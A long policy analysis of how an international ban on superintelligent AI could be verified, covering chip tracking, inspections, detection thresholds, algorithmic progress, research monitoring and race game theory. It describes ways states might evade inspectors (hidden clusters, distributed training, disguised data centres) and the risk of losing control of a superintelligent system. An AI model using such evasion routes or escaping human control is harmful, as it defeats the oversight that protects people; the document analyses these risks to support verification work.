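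Because clusters would have to be registered, an undeclared one would be a violation whether or not anyone was using it, so inspectors would not have to catch a forbidden training run in progress. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the building where they are installed. A factory whose output they could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to states outside the agreement. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this part of the plan, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the non-proliferation treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

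Once chips are in a declared building, inspectors have to find out what the chips are being used for. Koonin doubted that an outsider could tell a training run from a weather forecast, but the draft would let inspectors see much more than an outsider could, through continuous access to the building, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. They would mainly need to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. In a typical large training run, groups of chips process different batches of data and exchange their corrections to the model after every step, which takes a great deal of communication. Groups of chips that only answer users' questions hardly need to communicate. If inspectors allow only slow connections between groups, the chips can still run existing models but become very inefficient at training a large new one. The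 operator could also declare each job, and inspectors could repeat a small part of it on other machines to see whether the results matched.

The draft relies on challenge inspections for undeclared sites. A member that suspected another could request one, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each member would have to accept up to 20 inspections a year.

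This arrangement has a large gap, because the two countries most able to run a secret project could each block inspections of their own territory. Every challenge inspection needs the unanimous approval of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. A veto would arouse suspicion, but inspectors still couldn't see inside the building.

The United States and China would also keep using their own intelligence services. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring or hide AI work from them. The inspectorate would pass everything it learned to both governments unfiltered. Under the draft, employers could not enforce secrecy contracts against whistleblowers, governments could not punish them, and members would offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues also considered paying informants, but noted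 that states might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

### Which checks exist today

The checks that depend least on cooperation tend to be the most mature. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways of finding unauthorised training or data centres, and sorts them into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules about hardware. Satellites need no permission and already work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on data-centre construction, because what companies publish is incomplete, but treats them as one tool among several. Satellites can show a building and its power supply, but not what the chips inside are calculating.

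Governments can also already demand sales records, read electricity meters, send inspectors and install cameras. Much of the technology for monitoring what chips do is less advanced. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called this research early-stage and said that nobody was sure which approach would work. Ideally, a chip would report on its own use and resist tampering. Today's chips are not secure enough for this when the owner is a government that wants to cheat. The agreement's drafters cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand a competent state that fears being caught. They hope that engineers could adapt existing chips within one or two years after authorities had located them.

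*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a similar timescale, concluding that checking compliance with rules on AI in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would place purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, that could analyse the results without revealing secrets. The condition matters because Barnett wrote in 2026 that the work still needed to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

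Until monitoring improves, a state can switch its chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is crude, but it needs no new technology. The MIRI draft requires it wherever monitoring cannot give enough assurance. Large training runs could therefore be stopped in known buildings today, but a country might have to give up the everyday AI services that run on the same chips. Better monitoring would mainly reduce what countries have to give up, which would also make governments more willing to sign the ban.

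### What an inspector would see

Some arithmetic shows which projects these methods could find. Assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to an H100's rated speed, and that training uses 40% of that capacity. Each chip then contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

The table applies this to a run at the agreement's cap and to one 500 times larger, which stands in for frontier training.

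| Size of run | Chips | Time | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | about 5 years | 11 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | about 29 days | 0.7 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | about 4 years | 7 megawatts |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | about 145 days | 70 megawatts |

Cooling and other equipment might double the power needed. The times could also be shorter. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would reach the cap in two years, because they assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that lets the chips calculate about twice as fast.

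Sixteen chips fit into two servers and draw as much power as 16 homes, so an inspector would see nothing unusual from outside. Under the agreement, the owner would not have to declare them. The protection is that an owner would have to run the machines for years to exceed the cap, while better-equipped laboratories elsewhere were limited to the same amount of compute.

A thousand chips would fill about 125 servers, which might occupy one floor of an ordinary commercial building with a strong electricity supply. They could finish the forbidden run in a month. Scher and colleagues consider satellites unreliable for detecting clusters of this size and give electricity monitoring no role in finding them. Inspectors would need a lead from a supplier, a technician or a sales record. Once inside the building, they would immediately recognise the racks and cooling equipment.

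A building with 100,000 chips is hard to miss. Its substation, transmission lines and waste heat would be visible from above, and many contractors would have helped build it. Inspectors would probably have known about the site for years, so their remaining task would be to check what the chips were doing during the 145-day run.

A government might try to hide a frontier-sized run by using fewer chips. The run would take about four years with 10,000 chips, and the drafters think intelligence services can probably find sites of that size. With 1,000 chips, it would take 40 years.

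### Hidden chips and closed sites

These calculations assume that inspectors can trace the chips, but many chips have already left the recorded supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Even the lower figure would be enough for the last row of the table. Barnett adds that a falling share of untracked chips would not be reassuring if there were still enough of them for one dangerous run.

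The drafters reply that smuggled chips are dangerous only when someone connects a great many of them, which takes a large building that uses a lot of electricity. Digging a trench to hide the power line takes a long time and is visible to satellites. A data centre could pass for an aluminium smelter, which uses comparable power, so they suggest inspecting all smelters. They propose finding smaller collections by monitoring the repair trade, running sting operations and paying owners to hand in their chips.

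This answer works better against private owners than against governments. A company that hides chips risks a police raid, but the police will not raid a project that their own government is running. In his talk, Scher imagined American officials hearing that China had told its citizens to hand over their chips, and having no good way to know whether the citizens had complied. He hoped that international inspectors could check the process but thought this would be hard.

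Military data centres are a worse problem, since a government can have honest reasons for keeping foreigners out of them. Barnett points out that even if there is no secret project, each side still has to convince the other that its closed sites are harmless. The draft would allow sensitive sites to use more automated monitoring and admit inspectors less freely. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power supplies and records of chip purchases could reduce the uncertainty further. He also points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. These answers are reasonable for a military site with a few hundred chips, but much less convincing for a base with a large power supply, where the remote evidence would show that something big was running but not what it was. The rest of the agreement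 might then depend on whether the host was willing to let inspectors in.

States outside the agreement would have no duty to open their facilities to inspection. The drafters would cut them off from new chips and let them rent computing power only in monitored facilities. Existing business ties could help, because governments have some legal power over their own companies abroad. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and made an initial estimate, from public data, that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value. This suggests that the US government could reach many foreign data centres through their operators, although others operate slightly more than half by the same measure. Barnett thinks that diplomatic pressure or threats might contain a few states that refused to cooperate, unless they already had a large stock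 of hardware. He warns that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly.

The last difficulty is detecting distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model. The agreement already forbids it outside monitored facilities, because chips that work together count as a single cluster wherever they are. Using the assumptions in the table, five groups of 16 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 40,000 chips, or 2,500 groups of 16, for the same time. Both figures assume that slow connections between sites don't slow training, so the real numbers would be higher. Distributed training is therefore a serious way to evade the cap for runs just above it, but a frontier-sized run would need thousands of sites, and someone might notice any one of them.

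The drafters would restrict research into distributed training methods and limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder for those clusters to contribute to training a large model. Barnett says internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but he acknowledges that a competent adversary might disguise them. Inspectors could also lower the limit of 16 chips, though they would then have to monitor many more people. Leading companies and smaller groups are still publishing better ways to train models across distant sites.

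### How likely discovery is

The inequality in the first section depends on *p*, the chance that others catch a covert project in time. Scher and colleagues have published estimates in words rather than numbers. They call it easy to find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Scher gave much the same assessment in his talk. These are judgements by people who want the ban to work, and nobody has tested them against a government trying to hide a large cluster.

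However, several small chances of discovery can add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret project employs 200 people and that each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87%. A real government would choose loyal staff, tell most of them little and threaten their families, so their decisions would not be independent and the chance could be far lower. Even so, a larger project is easier to discover, and not only because it uses more electricity. A project that needs a large building for four years gives informants and foreign spies many more opportunities to expose it than one that needs a single floor for a month.

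It looks possible to reliably detect training runs on the scale of today's frontier, provided that the major powers accept inspectors and do not use their vetoes to protect secret sites. Runs near the cap might still escape reliable detection, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish one before an inspector had any reason to visit. The drafters accept this risk partly because they believe models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, using the methods of 2025, are not dangerous.

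That belief will eventually stop being true if methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in less than six years, and the thousand chips on one floor of a commercial building could then train it in a month. Barnett reports estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would shorten that time to about 18 months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, but much of that work may not need a large building that could be detected.

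## Whether research that needs little hardware can be detected

Much of the research that makes training cheaper consists of ideas, code and small experiments, which satellites cannot detect. This kind of research gives critics their best argument that AI research is too widespread to police.

### How long a compute cap would last

Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, which is 100 times the cap in the MIRI draft. If better methods divide the compute needed by *r* each year, the system will fit under the cap after

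log 100 ÷ log *r* years.

Published estimates of *r* run from about 3 to 60. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of roughly three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the trend from models' overall abilities. Its main result is a factor of six, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data.

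| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Years until 10²⁶ FLOP becomes 10²⁴ | Years until 16 chips could do the training in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The last column uses the earlier assumption about chip speed to show when the dangerous system would need 16 chips or fewer, which anyone could keep undeclared.

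Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters. Even at the slowest rate, the limit of 16 undeclared chips would have to fall to one chip within about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

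The draft would restrict any work that made general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish this work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

### Why the estimates differ

Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The MIRI estimate covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. It also measures catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers can match an existing ability with less compute. Aaron Scher, who made the estimate, took a series of scores on a widely used index of AI ability. For each score, he found the models that had reached it with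 less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to see how fast the compute needed was falling.

Some of those lines pass through only two or three models. On one, the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly 30,000 in a year, and on another by a factor of two. Scher's forecast was a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. But the critic also thought a factor of three was too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed for one level of performance would fall by a factor of about 13 over the next year.

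Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, wrote the Epoch AI newsletter and now guesses a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate the cap in the example would last two years. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running open models instead. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of about three a year, although the cost of running a model differs from the cost of training one.

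Catch-up can be fast because developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability and needed 3% of the compute. Distillation requires an existing model, so if a ban began before anyone had built a dangerous system, a covert project would have to make the discoveries itself and would probably progress more slowly than the catch-up figures suggest. If the ban began after such a system existed, covert projects could catch up at the faster rates.

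### How much a ban would slow progress

All these rates come from years when companies were rapidly increasing both their research and their computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the growth in computing power may explain most of the measured improvement. It attributes 88% of the gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

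Both changes save more compute in larger training runs. In the experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. As training runs grew, the increasing savings from the same few ideas looked like a stream of new discoveries. A compute cap would stop the savings from growing. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers ran no experiment above 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated their results to 10²³.

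Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress. He notes that in the year before he wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute. A compute cap would do little to stop this kind of progress, and a ban on research would have to cover people who write practice problems for models or select the text they learn from.

A ban would also reduce the number of people looking for improvements. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once the work was illegal and investors had left, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a fall to 10% would lengthen the table's 4.2 years to 42 and its 1.1 years to 11. The real delay would probably be shorter because researchers in a crowded field duplicate one another's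 work, so losing 90% of them would prevent fewer than 90% of the discoveries.

Some progress also comes in sudden jumps, which averages don't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have no warning of a similar discovery under a ban.

### How inspectors could look for research

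Scher's 2026 paper examines how governments could check that nobody was doing forbidden research, but leaves open exactly what the law would forbid. He considered three kinds of violator: a secret government project, a known AI company, and academics or small groups with little money. He gathered possible methods from arms control, policing and company security, dropped the least promising, and ranked the remaining 28 by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. None of these candidates has been tried on a hidden AI project.

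| Target | Methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software, review of research plans and papers |
| Declared chips | 5 | review of training runs, screening of what people ask AI models to do |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | secrecy about algorithms, limits on AI models that can do research |

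This research is hard to detect mainly because it needs so little equipment. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers made around half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

Engineers at leading companies report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a covert team with a small cluster might collect dozens of promising ideas without knowing which would work at scale. To find out, it would need a bigger computer, and most of those would be in declared data centres. Scher suggests that inspectors there should review the code for training runs and look for undisclosed methods. A new method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research, even if inspectors never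 found the laboratory. He considers this check one of the most valuable items on his list. The check would fail against a government that also had a large secret data centre.

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find covert projects. He cites an American programme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Search warrants could also help, because researchers usually write down their ideas and results. But a small team has fewer people who might talk. At the invented rate used earlier, a team of five would have a 5% chance of exposure within a year, compared with 87% for a staff of 200.

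Known companies would be easier to watch. Scher favours software that would read all of a company's code and, like the machine inspectors that Carl Shulman suggested, report only suspected violations. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the company submits all its code and that the AI reading it is hard to fool. Auditors could also work on site full-time, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The most intrusive methods include making researchers work in secure rooms without their phones and monitoring their work devices. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression.

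Several of the methods are weak by his own account. A skilled cheat could easily get employees to sign false statements of compliance. Polygraph tests might suggest where to look, but scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool. Inspectors could test AI models for unexplained improvements, but such tests cannot prove a violation, and they are useless if a project never shows anyone its model. Locks that let chips run only approved models resemble the copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

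Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban. On the evidence he presents, inspectors would have a reasonable chance of stopping large companies from doing forbidden research, but little chance of finding a few careful people with one server.

### How many people have the skills

It would help inspectors if only a few people could do the work. Using figures from the MIRI draft, Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors whom six developers listed for models such as GPT-5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. They raised the estimate to about 5,000 because some companies publish no such list. They think a few hundred people may be critical. David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget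 to develop a frontier model. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

These figures count people with different skills. Luan was talking about people who can manage an enormous training run, which a compute cap would already prevent. Someone who finds a better way to train a small model might not be among them. The contributor lists show who has worked at a leading company but not who could learn to do that work, and universities train more such people every year. Tens of thousands is a plausible estimate of how many people are likely to improve frontier methods in the near future, but a poor guide to how many might make an important discovery over several decades. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with commonly available hardware might be enough to work on alternatives to today's methods.

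Whether governments could monitor the people capable of this research depends largely on how many there are. If a team of interviewers can see two people a day for 200 days a year, 50 teams could interview 20,000 specialists annually, but 10 million people would require 25,000 teams. Governments could plausibly stay in regular contact with the specialists, but not with everyone who can program a neural network.

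Barnett adds that a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. That difficulty matters less if the government already employs capable people on classified work, because their absence from conferences would not attract attention. He also warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse monitoring. One response is to pay them to stay. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills, and Scher and colleagues propose similar incentives for AI researchers.

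### The American controls on encryption

The United States has already tried to restrict code that people could run at home. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a military item, so exporting it required a licence. Scher and colleagues cite these controls as a precedent and say that they held back the private development and use of cryptography. But the controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. His supporters also published PGP's source code as a book, which they could export despite the controls, and volunteers overseas scanned it into computers. The government moved most commercial encryption to milder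 rules later in 1996 and relaxed those in 2000.

The controls did affect companies. Netscape, for example, gave foreign customers a version of its web browser with deliberately weak encryption. A company with offices and shareholders could not act as Zimmermann had. The law delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, even though anyone determined to get it could.

A ban on AI research would have two advantages over the American export rules on encryption. Those rules left Americans free to study and use strong encryption at home, and many other countries had no comparable restrictions. A worldwide ban would leave fewer places to work openly. Also, PGP worked at full strength on a home computer as soon as someone copied it, but a better training method is of little use to people who lack the chips to apply it. Controlling chips could therefore limit some of the harm to the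 ban when research ideas leak.

Free speech would be an obstacle in the United States, as it was to restrictions on encryption. American law treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has not decided whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI methods would raise the same question for many more people.

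The history of encryption suggests that finished AI models would be harder to control than AI research. Like the encryption program PGP, a finished model is useful to anyone who has a copy, provided they also have enough chips to run it.

### When AI can do the research

Barnett describes 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to undo. He thinks governments could reverse four of them, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspectors. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips and advances in distributed training. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new approaches that need much less training compute, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. All five involve knowledge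 or software, which are harder to remove than chips because a government cannot make people forget a method or prove that it has deleted every copy of a file.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to develop another model that could. A model that can automate AI research might therefore qualify even if it seemed otherwise harmless. Training it might take a huge data centre, but anyone with a copy could run it on a few chips. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

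Such a model would undermine most methods for finding covert research, because interviews, rewards for informants and checks on where specialists work all depend on people. Scher points out that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but that sufficiently capable AI would leave computing power as the only requirement.

The evidence suggests that this change has begun but is not complete. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people who contribute code to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of work on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. The increase is large, but it comes from one project and concerns engineers with AI assistance, not AI working alone. Scher wrote in 2026 that humans were still important in the research process, but he expected this to change substantially within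 several years. He thought AI systems might do much or even all of the research by the time an international agreement took effect.

Automated researchers would still need to test their ideas, so a covert project with 16 chips would have to split the chips between running the researchers and running their experiments. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho leans towards thinking that a shortage of compute would prevent a runaway acceleration, although he leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, argues that even millions of virtual researchers might be slow to divide up a problem and combine their results. If either is right, a small hidden cluster is unlikely to produce superintelligence in a few weeks. Over ten years, however, even slow progress could bring a dangerous system within reach of the hidden chips.

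Inspectors could use AI as well. Many AI companies already screen what people ask their models to do, and they could add AI research to the forbidden uses. Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than closely monitoring people. He also suggests preventing developers from creating models that can do AI research. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of research skill. But nobody can yet establish the most a model can do, so a low score might mean only that the testers had failed to bring out its abilities. Screening would also miss any copy of a model running on undeclared chips.

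How easily inspectors could detect forbidden research therefore depends heavily on when a ban begins. Barnett wants governments to start requiring companies now to report their progress in automating research, because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance. Before that point, a forbidden project would need skilled people, who might reveal it, and usually a large computer to show that its ideas worked. If capable models were already circulating, a project could continue with a copy of one and a few chips, and inspectors would have to find those chips.

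## Why states and companies would be tempted to break a ban

Even if a small covert project could escape the inspectors, somebody would have to think it worth the risk. That may be less likely than critics of a ban since Kurzweil have assumed. They reason that somebody would take the risk because AI is so valuable, but a ban could still allow much of what makes AI valuable, and the forbidden systems might ruin whoever built them.

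### What a violator would gain

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. It also cites a projection of $200 billion a year in private investment. Both figures date from 2023, before much of the present boom in spending.

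These figures describe AI as a whole, but only part of the value depends on systems that a ban would forbid. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models and building specialised tools. The oncologists and farmers whom Koonin expects to resist restraint would keep the tools they have and lose only some later improvements. A violator would be tempted by the extra value of a forbidden system over the best legal one, which nobody can measure yet because the forbidden system doesn't exist.

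A company could earn a great deal from a system that did most intellectual work, but it would struggle to do so in secret. It could not advertise the system, and competitors would wonder how one firm had suddenly become so productive. It might hide the system for longer by using it only to design drugs or trade shares. A government does not need customers, so it would lose less by keeping such a system secret.

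Koonin lists intelligence collection, autonomous systems, cyber operations, planning and logistics among the military benefits of leading in AI. He expects the temptation to cheat will grow as AI becomes more decisive in war. Armed forces can adopt useful machines quickly. McGinnis reports that the United States had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007. But drones need only narrow AI, which most proposed bans would allow. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) suggest in *Beyond MAD?* that a belligerent government could use general AI to work out how to wreck a rival's economy, or to spread code that disabled power grids.

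The largest gain from breaking a ban would be the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that stopped every missile. The paper also reports that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them, and that other writers expect spies to erase any lead. If they are right, a government would gain much less from a secret programme.

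### How much detection would deter

The first section called the violator's gain *G*, its penalty *L*, and the chance that others catch it in time *p*. Rearranging the inequality given there shows that a party that weighs its chances will comply when

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

| Gain | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 40 | 71% |
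| 1,000 | 40 | 96% |

The chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends only on the ratio of the gain to the penalty. If the gain grows while the penalty stays the same, the required chance approaches 100%, which no inspectorate could achieve. This is the strongest argument for critics of a ban, because other countries can punish a violator only so much, but there is no obvious limit to what a government might hope to gain from superintelligence.

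However, *G* has to include the danger of the system itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controllable superintelligence is worth 100 to its builder and an uncontrollable one is worth −500. If the chance of losing control is 10%, the average gain is 40. If the chance is 20%, the average gain is −20, and a government that believed this would not build the system even if nobody were watching. A small change in a leader's estimate of the danger can therefore affect the decision more than a large change in inspection.

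Companies should be easier to deter than states, because they risk police raids, prison for their executives and the loss of any profitable legal business. The exception is a company that breaks the ban at its government's request.

### Two kinds of race

The calculation above treats other countries' behaviour as fixed, but a government's choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In this example, two states each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, and the numbers show how well one of them does.

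| | The rival restrains itself | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises can't solve it, because each state would still gain by breaking its word.

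If racing alone is worth 3 and mutual restraint is worth 4, a state that trusts its rival does better to hold back. This is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Either can catch a hare alone, but one who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry. If the chance that the rival restrains itself is *x*, restraint is worth 4*x* on average and racing is worth 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), so restraint is better when *x* is above 2/3.

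A state that holds back alone gets 0 in both games, so the fear of falling behind is the same in each. The games differ only in whether a state would want to race if it were sure that nobody else would. We therefore can't conclude that the race is a prisoner's dilemma just because states fear coming second.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They were answering people who wanted the United States to build superintelligence in a crash programme like the one that produced the atomic bomb. For the sake of argument, they accept two of their opponents' assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about survival.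 They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

A race could start a war. If an American project were about to leave China defenceless, China would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project finished. The United States could not easily hide such a large project. Chinese spies might also steal the research, which would give China less reason to attack but erase the American lead.

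The builder could also lose control of the system. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that no rival can catch up, and that pace would leave little time to make the system safe. Losing control would be catastrophic, because a system that gave its builder a decisive advantage would be stronger than any army.

Even if the United States won the race to build general AI and could control the system, the few people in charge of it could overpower Congress and the courts. This might end the democracy that the system was meant to defend.

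Katzke and Futerman argue that, given these dangers, each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only if it expected the other to. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Their table lists the two states' payoffs in the reverse of the usual order.) With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could work with far from perfect verification and that states would rarely need to enforce it.

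Another example in Katzke and Futerman's paper is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is on the verge of building a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state that cares only about survival will go ahead. With these numbers, the United States would stop only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build a superintelligence, compared with 11% in the other example. How good verification has to be depends almost entirely on which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

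The argument is also less persuasive to someone who rejects its assumptions. If AI brings large but gradual advantages, as electricity did, no country gains the power to disarm its rivals. The rivals then have less reason to start a war, and engineers have more time to make each system safe. Each country would still want to be ahead. Katzke and Futerman say that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to separate and AI will spread through the whole economy. They expect arms control for superintelligence to be more likely to succeed as long as nobody has built it. Their argument therefore supports a ban on superintelligence much more strongly than a ban on general AI.

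Rendall and colleagues also favour cooperation, but are less sure about the danger of war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Another weakness is that leaders, not states, make decisions. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman describe would be a disaster for a country's citizens, but an ambitious ruler might see it as a reason to build the system.

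### How dangerous the prize has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, works out when one game turns into the other. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets nothing. If one side builds it, there is some chance of doom for everyone, and otherwise that side wins. Restraint can hold when

chance of doom > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*),

where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the cost of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom has to exceed 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. This is the deterrence condition again, with doom as the penalty and loss of control in place of detection. A state that believes the danger is above this level has a reason to comply that doesn't depend on inspectors.

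The post also points out that the cost of losing the race does not appear in the formula, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But fear of losing does raise how much each side must trust the other before holding back. Suppose the chance of doom is 20%, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the post's payoffs imply that a state should hold back once it is 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, the state needs to be 71% confident.

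One commenter on the post added that an individual leader might value winning far more than these ratios imply. A leader who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying in a few decades and living almost forever.

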